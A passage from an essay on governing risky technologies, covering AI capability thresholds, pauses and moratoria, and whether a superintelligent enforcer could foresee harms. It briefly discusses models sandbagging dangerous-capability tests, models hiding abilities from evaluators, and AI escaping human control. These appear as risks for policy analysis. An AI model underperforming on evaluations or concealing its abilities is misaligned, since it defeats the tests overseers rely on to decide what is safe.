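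The European Union's AI Act combines both kinds of rule. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) present the Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, partly because companies can test AI under official supervision before selling it, and authorities can stop a test that reveals serious risks. Kolt and colleagues are less satisfied because the Act defines systemic risk by effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", and they think the worst failures of complicated systems are often ones that nobody foresaw.

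### The difficulty of forecasting AI's abilities

Even leading experts can badly misjudge what AI will be able to do, which makes it harder for governments to prepare before there is evidence of harm. Kolt and colleagues recall that the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2 per cent of them, but OpenAI's o3 soon solved more than 25 per cent.

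Bengio and colleagues think AI progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI begins to speed up AI research. A government that planned for a slowdown would have far too little time if progress accelerated.

One forecast that was too low does not show that the next will be, and people who underestimate what a model can do may still overestimate the harm it will cause. But a plan that depends on predicting when a dangerous ability will arrive is fragile, because the ability may arrive much earlier than predicted.

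### Preparing for harm that nobody has predicted

A society can depend less on forecasts if it builds resilience, the capacity to withstand a shock and recover from it. Bengio and colleagues think resilience is important because other safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents.

Their examples include strengthening critical infrastructure and developing tools to detect AI-generated content. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is safer from AI attacks, human hackers and power cuts, and its managers do not need to know which will come first.

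In the enforcer's model, resilience reduces the loss from a disaster, so better preparation would let society permit more research. If the enforcer has an even chance of stopping a danger later, cutting the possible loss from 10,000 to 1,000 raises the minimum risk that justifies a ban from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 500.

Resilience helps most against harms that spread as organisations adopt AI, because slow adoption gives governments time to notice them. It helps less against an AI system that escapes human control or helps a few people make a biological weapon, since neither harm depends on hospitals and banks reorganising to use AI. It would do little against a catastrophe that nobody survived.

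### Thresholds fixed in advance

Governments and companies can also decide now how they will respond if a particular danger appears. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, reports that the legal scholar Matthijs Maas doubts that bans on AI techniques would work, because most techniques have both good and bad uses. Maas would focus on a system's capabilities instead.

The designers of a capability threshold name a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and choose a test for it. They then commit to a particular response if a model passes the test, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or pausing development. This is often called an if-then commitment. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues found that these documents differ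 in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set and the actions that follow, and that most such measures are voluntary.

Thresholds help settle what evidence would, in Collingridge's word, "warrant" control. People agree on that evidence before anyone knows which companies will lose money from the control, so it is harder to demand more proof later. Thresholds are also based on what a model can do, and evidence of that usually comes before evidence of harm. In 2025, several companies went further and added safeguards to new models because their tests *could not rule out* that the models would help novices develop weapons, without requiring evidence that a model had already done so.

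The US government has already delayed a release on similar grounds. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that the model's capabilities could be assessed. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of concerns about their hacking abilities.

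A threshold is useful only if the test behind it is reliable. Some models have performed worse on tests than they could, a behaviour called sandbagging. Simple measures, such as the computing power used in training, are harder to evade but are weaker indicators of danger, and developers can now improve a model's performance by giving it more computing power when people use it. Casper and colleagues still defend thresholds based on computing power or cost for process rules, because a false alarm does little harm. A threshold that stops a project needs a much more reliable test.

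The designers also have to leave enough time to respond. Suppose a model's score on a dangerous task doubles every four months. If a company tests its models every three months and takes another five to prepare safeguards, the score can quadruple in the eight months before the safeguards are ready, so the threshold must be no more than a quarter of the dangerous level. If the score doubles every two months, it can grow sixteenfold, and the threshold must be no more than a sixteenth. Designers who underestimate the pace of progress will set the threshold too high.

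### Waiting periods and power to block training

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for American legislation on frontier AI: mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government would be able to block risky training.

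Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build it. The enforcer's model, which offers a choice between banning and waiting, leaves out developers' ability to change the risk. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible and would sacrifice great benefits, and because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

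The risk assessments, audits and evaluators address the knowledge problem. Evaluators with access similar to an employee's could see evidence that companies do not publish, but they would still lack evidence that nobody has.

The speed limit mainly addresses the control problem. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

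A fixed wait slows progress most when progress would otherwise be fastest. If every step needed its own wait, a 90-day rule would allow about four steps a year, a 60-day rule about six, and a 14-day rule about 26, however quickly AI did the research. The law would have to define "much stronger" carefully, or a company could take many steps, each too small to count. The wait also gives people time to study the finished model, but 60 days may not be enough to find an ability that the model hides.

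The power to block training addresses the control problem most directly, and it requires the earliest judgment. Officials would have to decide before the model existed, based on what they knew about its predecessors and its training plans. Waiting until the model was finished would provide better evidence, but somebody might steal it, or it might already be dangerous inside the company.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Putting the rules into law would meet part of this objection, though lawmakers would still need advice on the details from people outside the leading companies.

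### Limits measured by perplexity

Controlling the pace of frontier AI development requires a way to measure how far it has advanced. One option is to set a limit on a model's general ability that no company may exceed until it has shown that its safeguards are adequate.

Such a limit addresses the control problem by stopping development while people can still manage it. In Collingridge's dilemma, the knowledge problem falls on regulators, who know too little to justify control. The limit shifts that problem to companies, which cannot go ahead if they know too little about their safeguards.

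The companies would need a common measure of ability. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (In practice it predicts words and pieces of words.) Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of those probabilities)

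Suppose a model gives the three correct words in a short passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 1/64 is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, so the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

Perplexity has some advantages as an early warning. A company can calculate it during training, without asking the model to do anything dangerous. It also usually falls smoothly as developers use more data and computing power, so they can often predict it.

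But a model can keep improving after its perplexity has stopped falling. Bengio and colleagues found that recent improvements have come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training. In one of these, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for results such as a correct proof or a working program. This can make it much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its model more powerful and still comply.

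Kolt and colleagues note that developers can predict how a model's overall training score will improve, but not which particular abilities it will gain. Two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in their ability to design a virus or break into a computer network.

Perplexity could still help decide which models to inspect, because a false alarm would waste only some of the inspectors' time. It is much less suitable for deciding which models are safe to build, because a company could stay within the limit and still produce a dangerous one.

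## Making an early judgment correctable

Any rule that governments adopt before the evidence is in, whether it concerns AI models or mirror bacteria, may turn out to be too strict or too weak. Collingridge thought people would always make mistakes about technology, so he looked for decisions that would do little harm if they were wrong. Genus and Stirling find that people cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

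### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge wanted decisions to be "corrigible", or correctable. AI researchers now use the same word for a system that accepts correction. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake causes only small losses, which they can end quickly and at little expense.

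Collingridge had several measures of how correctable a decision is. One is its control cost, the expense of correcting a mistake. Another is the time people need to discover and correct it. He also asked how sensitive the outcome is to error, meaning how much worse off people are after a wrong choice than after the right one, and whether people can still switch to another technology after the decision.

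Suppose a country can order either one huge power station or twenty small ones. If demand falls short of the forecast, it can cancel the last ten small stations, but half of a huge station is useless. The small stations may produce more expensive electricity, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility usually costs money. Where nobody can estimate the control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they have chosen badly.

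Officials can apply some of these measures without predicting a technology's effects. When they order a power station, they know its size, roughly how long it will take to build and how much they must spend before it produces anything. Collingridge avoided part of the knowledge problem by asking how easily people could change a technology instead of how likely it was to do harm. He also wanted people to keep looking for mistakes for as long as anyone could still debate the decision, even after the technology was entrenched.

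This approach owes much to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can show a theory is false by testing it but can never prove it true. Collingridge thought the same of decisions. Nobody can fully justify a decision about a new technology, and officials who believe they must are under pressure to hide what they don't know. Collingridge also distrusted attempts to turn ignorance into probabilities, so he would probably have disliked the enforcer's model, which requires a probability of catastrophe.

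Collingridge took his politics largely from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who favoured changing policy in small steps while the affected groups continually adjust to one another. Collingridge wanted rival groups to share power, each with a veto, and concluded that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps.

### Criticisms of the remedy

Some critics said that Collingridge treated technology as separate from society, which had to control it from outside. He replied in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find the reply somewhat defensive, but it is fair, because much of his writing on entrenchment concerns firms, experts and governments.

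Genus and Stirling think Collingridge was weaker on who should take part in decisions. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have influence, but did not explain how to identify them beforehand or how they could prevail against powerful interests. Small steps also seem a poor answer to problems such as climate change, which require rapid and widespread change. Genus and Stirling suggest that many small steps can add up to a transformation, but admit that the tension remains.

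Croy objects that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on keeping a technology correctable. In 1908, people had neither the foresight nor the instruments to work out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. The money spent on flexibility might also be wasted if mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial. People searching for a cure for AIDS might reasonably choose a faster but less flexible route.

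Croy makes a similar objection to the advice to keep options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, so the advice is useful only to someone who can tell which ones will matter. He concludes that people need some ability to predict harm before they can decide how much flexibility is worth. He would include some correctable technologies among those under development but would not require all of them to be correctable.

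An enforcer can accept most of this. If it has reason to think that a mistake could be catastrophic, Croy's reasoning supports sacrificing a great deal to keep that mistake correctable. With some research, however, no sacrifice can make mistakes correctable.

### When the first error is final

Trial and error works only if people survive the error and can still change course. Nobody could undo a physics experiment that had destroyed the planet, or remove a mirror bacterium that had spread through the world's soil. Monitoring would reveal such mistakes too late to correct them.

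Collingridge's advice to avoid decisions that people cannot take in small steps still implies that they should not permit research whose first error could be final. Banning the research is also a decision made in ignorance. A ban looks much more correctable, because officials can lift it and scientists can then do the research, but it does less well on Collingridge's measures than that suggests.

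The main difficulty is discovering the mistake. An accident may reveal that an authority was wrong to permit dangerous research. A mistaken ban on harmless research is harder to detect because no catastrophe follows, just as the ban's supporters predicted. The ban may also stop the only work that would show it to be unnecessary, as a complete ban on recombinant DNA research would have done.

A ban can also become harder to lift as time passes. Herzog and Parson (2016) describe an example from American research on human embryos in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*. In 1974 Congress imposed a four-month suspension of federal funding for research on living embryos and fetuses while a commission considered the matter. The government lifted the suspension in 1975, but its new rules required an ethics board to review proposals. The board's charter and funding ran out in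 1980 and nobody renewed them, so the research could not get federal money even though no law forbade it.

Congress wrote the prohibition into law in 1985 and lifted it in 1993. A few years later it again refused to fund research that destroys embryos, this time through a clause in the annual health budget. When Herzog and Parson wrote, Congress had included a version of that clause in every later health budget. Some scientists gave up promising work or moved to places with fewer restrictions.

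Much of the opposition was moral, so no experiment could have resolved it. Research with private or state money continued throughout. But between 1980 and 1985, nobody had to win a moral argument to keep federal money away from the research, because the body with the power to approve it no longer existed.

### The cost of a provisional hold

An enforcer can try to avoid such entrenchment with a provisional hold, a temporary restriction that ends on a set date or after a set event unless officials give reasons for renewing it. In the earlier model, the enforcer chose between banning a research direction now and waiting to stop it later. Suppose it can first impose a hold, which causes a loss D through delay, inspection and study, and has a chance r of settling whether the research is dangerous.

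If the hold settles the question, the enforcer bans dangerous research or permits harmless research, and makes no mistake. Otherwise it faces the original choice again. On average:

cost of a hold = D + (1 − r) × (cost of the better original choice)

As before, let the chance of catastrophe be 1 in 1,000 and the loss 10,000 times the benefit of one harmless direction. If the enforcer has no chance of stopping the danger later (q = 0), the expected loss, in units of that benefit, is 10 from waiting and 0.999 from a ban, so the ban is the better original choice. Now suppose a hold loses 0.1 and has an even chance of settling the question. If a ban follows when the question stays unsettled, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.999, or about 0.60.

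The table also shows the cost of a hold when q is 0.95, which makes waiting the better original choice.

| Chance that the hold settles the question (r) | Cost of the hold if q = 0 (a ban costs 0.999) | Cost of the hold if q = 0.95 (waiting costs 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

When q is zero, the hold is better than a ban if r is above about 0.10. When q is 0.95, the hold is better than waiting only if r is above 0.20. A hold that prevents scientists from studying the danger has an r close to zero, so the enforcer bears the losses from the hold without learning more about the danger.

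If the question is still open when the hold ends, the enforcer can renew it. If every hold had a 50% chance of settling the question, the enforcer would need two on average, at a total cost of 0.2. But scientists will probably answer the easier questions first, so r may fall with each renewal. Once r drops below about 0.10, another hold costs more than a permanent ban.

The calculation assumes that officials lift the hold when research proves harmless. If they fail to lift it in four out of five such cases, a hold with r at 0.5 causes as much loss as a permanent ban.

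The model also assumes that the enforcer can make everyone obey. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody carries out the research in secret during the hold. With q at zero, this adds 0.5 to the expected loss from the hold, raising it from 0.60 to about 1.10. The same risk would last longer under a permanent ban, so the hold might still be the better of the two, but both would be much less effective than they are in the model.

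People could also learn less if only some obey a restriction. Just Security, a law and policy publication, warns that a moratorium on solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, might restrain only the states, funders and scientists who already behave responsibly. They are probably also the most likely to study the danger and publish their findings, so r could fall while the risky work continued elsewhere.

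### What happened at the review dates

The moratorium on dumping radioactive waste at sea had a review date from the beginning. Countries had dumped such waste since the 1940s. A 1972 treaty, the London Convention, banned dumping highly radioactive waste, but some countries kept dumping the less radioactive kind, which most scientists thought did little harm. After a campaign by Greenpeace, the treaty's members adopted a voluntary moratorium on dumping any radioactive waste in 1983, while experts prepared an assessment for 1985.

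The experts reached no conclusion about the risk, and the members then extended the moratorium indefinitely and asked a new panel to report by 1993. According to Herzog and Parson, that panel found no evidence of significant harm but also made general statements about the need to protect the sea, so each side could cite its reports. In 1993 the members banned the dumping altogether, with a review every 25 years. Five countries abstained and none voted against.

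The first hold therefore failed to settle the question, which the model allows for. The second produced fairly reassuring evidence but ended in a ban. By then public pressure had led some countries to find other ways to dispose of the waste, and most governments had turned against dumping. The ban may have been sensible once alternatives existed, but the evidence about risk did little to bring it about. A narrow enforcer would have had no reason to impose it, since nobody had shown that the waste threatened a catastrophe.

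Not everyone obeyed, either. The Soviet Union routinely dumped waste, which Russia officially denied until a 1993 report revealed it. Britain planned to continue dumping but stopped when its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste.

Clearer evidence did not end the moratorium on commercial whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all catch limits to zero from 1986, and to reconsider after a scientific report in 1990. The report concluded that whalers could sustainably hunt some stocks under quotas. The members kept the moratorium until they could agree on new procedures to make sure whalers respected the limits, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned. Some governments and campaigners opposed killing any whales, however many there were.

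The Commission's voting rules also made the moratorium hard to lift. Changing a catch limit requires a three-quarters majority, so once the limit was zero, just over a quarter of the members could keep it there.

Influenza researchers made the opposite mistake and lifted a hold too soon. In January 2012, after two laboratories altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals, 39 leading researchers stopped such work for sixty days. They later extended the pause indefinitely, then announced in January 2013 that they would resume work in countries that had approved guidelines. At that point, officials had not finished a risk assessment that the US National Institutes of Health had called for, and most countries had no specific rules. One critic complained that many of the scientists had spent the pause justifying themselves instead of listening. In October 2014, after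 safety failures at several federal laboratories, the US government announced its own funding pause.

The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research came closer to what a provisional hold should do, because it ended in precautions that let most of the work resume. The scientists had an advantage over the other groups because almost everyone involved wanted the research to go ahead if it was safe. A review date is much less useful if the people deciding have already made up their minds or stand to gain from a particular answer.

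### Designing a hold that can end

An expiry date forces officials to reconsider the question, but somebody has to decide what happens if they cannot agree. If research resumes automatically, a deadlocked committee could permit a catastrophe by doing nothing. In the example with q at zero and r at 0.5, a permanent ban is better than a hold if the hold has more than about a 9 per cent chance of lapsing by accident while the question is still open. If the restriction continues automatically, opponents of the research can keep it in force by refusing to agree to anything else.

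The countries that banned mining in Antarctica in 1991 compromised on a fifty-year moratorium, after which they may hold a conference to review it. At the request of the United States, they also agreed that if somebody proposes rules for mining and the rules do not take effect within three years, any country may withdraw and start mining after two more years. This prevents any one country from preserving the moratorium forever just by blocking new rules, and it gives the other countries five years' warning before mining starts.

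Such an exit would be unsafe for research in which the first error could be irreversible, because a country could leave without showing that the work was harmless. It would be safer for a deadlock over such research to extend the hold once, for a few months, and send the decision to an outside panel. The panel would have to publish its reasons, or at least record them, so that the next reviewers could check whether those reasons still applied.

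Officials should also say what evidence would end the hold. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023) describes a proposed moratorium on large-scale attempts to alter the climate. The Commission set no time limit and named only two general conditions for ending the moratorium: enough knowledge to support an informed decision, and an adequate system of governance. Legal Planet argues that nobody could specify the conditions exactly in advance or set a realistic end date, because nobody knows how quickly damage from climate change will grow.

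That is a good reason not to promise an end date, but officials can set a review date without knowing when they will have an answer. General conditions also make it easy to keep a hold forever, since someone can always say that scientists do not yet know enough. Officials could list the results that would count as evidence of safety and let later reviewers add to the list. A particular result would then lead them to relax a restriction, like a capability threshold in reverse. A narrow enforcer would have one advantage over the whaling commission, because its mandate would let it consider only evidence about catastrophe, so it could not renew a hold on the basis of moral objections to the research.

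Scientists must be able to study the danger during the hold, or r will be close to zero. This is easier if they can separate the study from the dangerous work, as biologists can when they test the parts of a mirror bacterium. But in climate engineering, a small outdoor experiment differs from a global intervention only in scale. Herzog and Parson discuss a proposal for two limits, a low one below which research may proceed and a much higher one above which the moratorium applies. Some methods may need experiments spanning hundreds or thousands of kilometres, so scientists might not learn enough below the low limit.

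People can also abuse an exception for research. The whaling moratorium allows countries to kill whales for science, and Japan used this exception to kill thousands more. An enforcer could reduce the abuse by requiring researchers to get each study approved in advance by independent scientists and to publish their results unless publication would be dangerous.

Even a generous exception for research may not work as intended. Just Security argues that people usually come to describe a moratorium as stricter than it is. In 2010, for instance, the members of an international treaty on biodiversity only invited governments to consider guidance against geoengineering, and explicitly allowed some small-scale scientific work. If funders believe that a rule forbids all research, they may refuse to pay for studies that it permits. The enforcer might therefore have to fund research into the danger.

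Legislators can also make mistakes in defining the work they restrict. In 1997, after scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep, an American commission proposed a moratorium of three to five years on creating a child by the same method and warned legislators to write the law narrowly. A Senate bill the next year would have made it a crime to use the method to create any human embryo, and drug companies, doctors and researchers helped to defeat it. Some states and countries passed restrictions on cloning, but scientists later developed techniques that the narrower or badly written ones did not cover.

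Herzog and Parson conclude more generally that a broad definition stops valuable research, while a very narrow one may soon restrict almost nothing. An enforcer can begin with a narrow definition only if it can change the definition quickly when researchers find another way to do the same thing. It would also need to narrow the definition just as quickly when part of the work proved safe.

### Who should adjust the controls

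In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson argues that authorities should intervene early, and that they must therefore be able to tighten, loosen or redraw restrictions as they learn more. He would also give more power to technically competent bodies, including some authority to decide which technologies and uses the rules cover.

Parson acknowledges that this would move some power from elected institutions to experts. Researchers and companies would need a way to challenge decisions against them, and the public would need a way to hold the experts to account. The change would also weaken a long-standing presumption that research may proceed unless there is a well-established and compelling reason to stop it. He defends his proposals as a middle course between regulation that achieves little and the sweeping prohibitions some people have begun to demand.

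The objection about accountability concerns accuracy as well as fairness, because outsiders often find mistakes experts miss. Collingridge wanted experts to disagree in public. Robert Kehoe's mistaken threshold for lead survived for decades partly because almost nobody else was studying the subject. If one agency sets the limits, judges the evidence and decides when to lift a hold, its errors could last just as long. Genus and Stirling conclude that democracy is the most responsible way to govern innovation.

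But democratic control can make a restriction harder to correct. Congress could have dropped the clause restricting embryo research in any of its yearly votes, but it kept renewing it. If every affected group had a veto, as Collingridge wanted, any of them could block an urgent hold or keep an unnecessary one in place.

Different people could hold these powers. Elected representatives could decide how much risk is acceptable and how often to review each hold, while a technical body adjusted the definitions between reviews. Researchers and members of the public could force an early review by presenting new evidence, which would let them expose mistakes, but they could not block the result.

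The arrangement depends on outsiders knowing why the enforcer imposed a hold. For some research, publishing the reasons would show people how to cause the catastrophe, as a public warning about "easy nukes" would. The enforcer could instead show the evidence to a small group of outside scientists with the power to end the hold. They would have fewer critics than scientists who publish openly, so if they repeated the enforcer's mistake, it might go unnoticed for years.

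## Whether a superintelligent enforcer would escape the dilemma

Review dates and outside panels protect people from an enforcer's mistakes, so they would be less necessary if the enforcer seldom made any. A superintelligence, a machine far better than any human at every kind of intellectual work, might be that reliable. Goertzel wanted only mildly superhuman intelligence for his AI Nanny. If a much stronger machine could foresee harms and stop them in time, Collingridge's dilemma might apply only to human authorities.

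### The case that it would

Much of the delay in discovering the danger of CFCs came from nobody asking where the gas would end up. A machine that investigated this for every new compound, as soon as a chemist made it, might have identified the danger before many people owned a refrigerator that used CFCs.

Better prediction would also reduce needless bans. In the earlier example of 500 research directions, a moderately reliable warning sign led the enforcer to ban about 50. Suppose a superintelligence misses one in 1,000 catastrophic directions and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless ones. If each direction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being catastrophic, it will flag about one of the 500 on average, and that one has an even chance of being catastrophic. The chance that at least one of the others is catastrophic is about 1 in 2,000, so nearly all research could continue.

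A superintelligence could also reduce the control problem by acting faster and in more places. It could read laboratories' orders for materials as they arrived, and send inspectors or robots to several countries on the same day. If it recognised 99 per cent of dangers in time and could stop 99 per cent of those, its chance of stopping a dangerous direction later (q) would be about 0.98. If a catastrophe were 10,000 times as bad as losing one harmless direction, it would then need to ban only directions with more than about a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe, compared with 1 in 1,000 at a q of 0.90.

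### Prediction from known physics

One model for such prediction is exploratory engineering, associated mainly with the nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg define it as "the art of figuring out what techniques are compatible with known physics" and within plausible reach of human scientists. Ćirković quotes their definition and proposes using exploratory engineering to map dangerous technologies.

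The method works because engineers can choose which design to analyse. If they are unsure of a material's strength by a factor of two, they can design the part to be four times as strong as necessary, so the uncertainty no longer matters. The resulting design may be clumsy, but it is enough to show that such a machine is possible. A superintelligence could do this for thousands of potential weapons without building any of them.

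A superintelligent enforcer would find it harder to show that research was safe than to show that it was dangerous. One working design is enough to prove that a line of research could lead to a weapon, but proving that it could not requires ruling out every design, including those that depend on discoveries nobody has made. An enforcer that relied on exploratory engineering would therefore find many reasons to ban research and few conclusive reasons to permit it. It would still have to decide how much unresolved risk to accept.

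Exploratory engineering also starts from known physics, but physicists build colliders to go beyond it. The method is therefore of little use for assessing a Type-0 risk that arises from an undiscovered law of nature.

### Facts that require an experiment

A more intelligent designer of the Castle Bravo bomb might have noticed that the predicted yield rested on an untested assumption about one isotope of lithium. But someone would still have had to measure the isotope's behaviour, preferably on a small scale, unless the designer could calculate it reliably from theory.

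Some systems also magnify small errors. If the error in a forecast of how an organism will spread doubles every month, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten months, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A superintelligence might find a better forecasting method, but better data alone would not let it forecast much further ahead.

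Current AI systems predict experiments better than chance but not very well. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, gave AI agents the details of laboratory experiments and asked them to predict how the results would rank. One task was to rank thirteen versions of a chemical reaction, each with a different additive, by how much product they yielded. Agents had up to eight hours and could search the web and run simulations. A perfect ranking scored 1, and random rankings averaged 0.

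On 100 public tasks, the best of thirteen combinations of model and settings scored 0.478, roughly equivalent to ordering two out of three pairs correctly. Extra effort did not help; GPT-6 Astra typically took almost five times as long at its highest setting as at its medium one but scored no higher. When agents ran simulations and still did badly, they had usually calculated something convenient that did not determine the result.

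The agents' rankings also agreed with one another more closely (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), because the agents relied on the same rules of thumb. An authority that asked several models and took their agreement as confirmation would be overconfident.

These scores can't show how well a superintelligence would do. Tu and colleagues left out easy trends and chose most of the public tasks partly for their difficulty. They think the agents' main weakness was scientific judgment, which could improve. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error better reasoning could remove without new measurements.

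### Knowing when to run the experiment

An enforcer can do without some predictions if it knows which ones it cannot make. *SciPredict* (2026) found that human experts are good at telling which outcomes they can predict. They were right about 80 per cent of the time on questions they thought they could answer from established principles, and about 5 per cent on questions they thought required an experiment. The AI models in the study could not make this distinction reliably. An enforcer with the same weakness would be as confident about the dangers it had misunderstood as about those it had understood correctly.

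Later models do somewhat better when they forecast experiments of their own. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models recent papers on language processing and had them propose 415 small experiments. The models stated the probability that each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and other AI agents then attempted every experiment. Kanke graded the forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the experiment passes and 0.64 if it fails.

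The models averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who knew only how often such experiments passed. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the experiment descriptions, did about as well as the copy that had searched the literature and designed the experiments. Four models were overconfident, and two, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, were underconfident.

AI does much better when it can learn from results as it goes. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts the same open-ended problems in AI research. The competitors decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's result in less than half the computing time. Among leading models, this advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that they deliberately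 chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results.

A superintelligence might therefore gain more from experimenting quickly than from predicting without experiments. That would make a provisional hold more useful, because experiments would be more likely to settle the question before the hold ended. But this requires a safe experiment, and there may be none if the first trial could be catastrophic.

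### Choosing between research proposals

An enforcer also has to judge research that nobody has started. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

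The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60 per cent of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the experts in 77 per cent. Almost every other model scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test is weak evidence of which model is better. But the results suggest that this kind of judgment has not improved along with the models' other abilities.

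A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had the resources to reach a considered opinion. The test also scores agreement with experts' preferences rather than how the research turned out, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out. In a study that Kanke describes, experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers had carried them out. A superintelligence that understood a field much better than the experts would sometimes disagree with them and get a lower score even though it was right.

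Other tests suggest that models are weaker at choosing questions than at answering them. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In Kanke's study, only 5 per cent of the experiments opened a new direction. This weakness is serious for an enforcer, because the danger of CFCs went unnoticed when no one thought to ask about it. But these results describe models in late 2026, and a machine that still had the weakness would hardly count as a superintelligence.

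### People who respond to the enforcer

An enforcer with perfect knowledge of physics would still have to predict what people will do with a technology. Some of their behaviour is predictable. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, who report that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. But the participants in such experiments usually don't know what the forecaster expects of them.

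Predicting what researchers will do is harder. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models propose research from the literature available in 2025, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers published in 2026. The proposals covered the tasks and methods that scientists went on to work on, but rarely matched their specific approaches. An enforcer with the same limitation might predict that chemists would look for cheaper ways to enrich uranium, but not which method they would try.

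People would also react to the enforcer. If it announced that it might ban a field next year, some scientists would leave and others would hurry to finish their work. A government might infer from the announcement that the field was important and start a secret programme. The enforcer could try to include these reactions in its forecast, but it would then be predicting the effects of a decision it had not yet made.

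Someone determined to avoid the enforcer can also make prediction useless by choosing at random. Suppose a group can hide its work at any of ten sites, and the enforcer has time to inspect only one. A superintelligence may be able to predict a choice made by habit, but if the group rolls a fair ten-sided die and keeps the result secret, even a superintelligent enforcer has only a 10 per cent chance of finding the work. To do better, the enforcer must rely on surveillance instead of foresight, by inspecting more sites or watching the group more closely.

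### Rivals with the same tools

The case for escape assumes that the enforcer becomes much more capable and nobody else does. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, a run by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as one by a human expert, and many researchers can use such models. Some of those researchers may be careless or hostile.

Suppose a dangerous line of research leaves a control window of 24 months. The enforcer needs six months to understand the danger and six more to visit laboratories, remove equipment and arrange substitutes, so it finishes with a year to spare. If it learns to think ten times faster, it needs 6.6 months in total. But if AI also makes the research ten times faster, the window shrinks to 2.4 months and the enforcer finishes too late. It would be less able to prevent the catastrophe despite being more intelligent, because thinking faster does not speed up the physical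 work of enforcement.

The figures overstate the problem for much of biology and chemistry, where researchers also have to wait for cells to grow and reactions to finish. They are more realistic for research done mostly on computers, including much research on AI.

To keep its lead, the enforcer would probably have to stop anyone from building a rival. Goertzel's AI Nanny would do this because it would be instructed to prevent the development of technologies that threaten its goals. The enforcer would then have to classify advanced AI research as dangerous very early, although that research might also produce great benefits. To avoid many later bans, it would have to impose one of the largest bans at the start.

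### A classification that people cannot check

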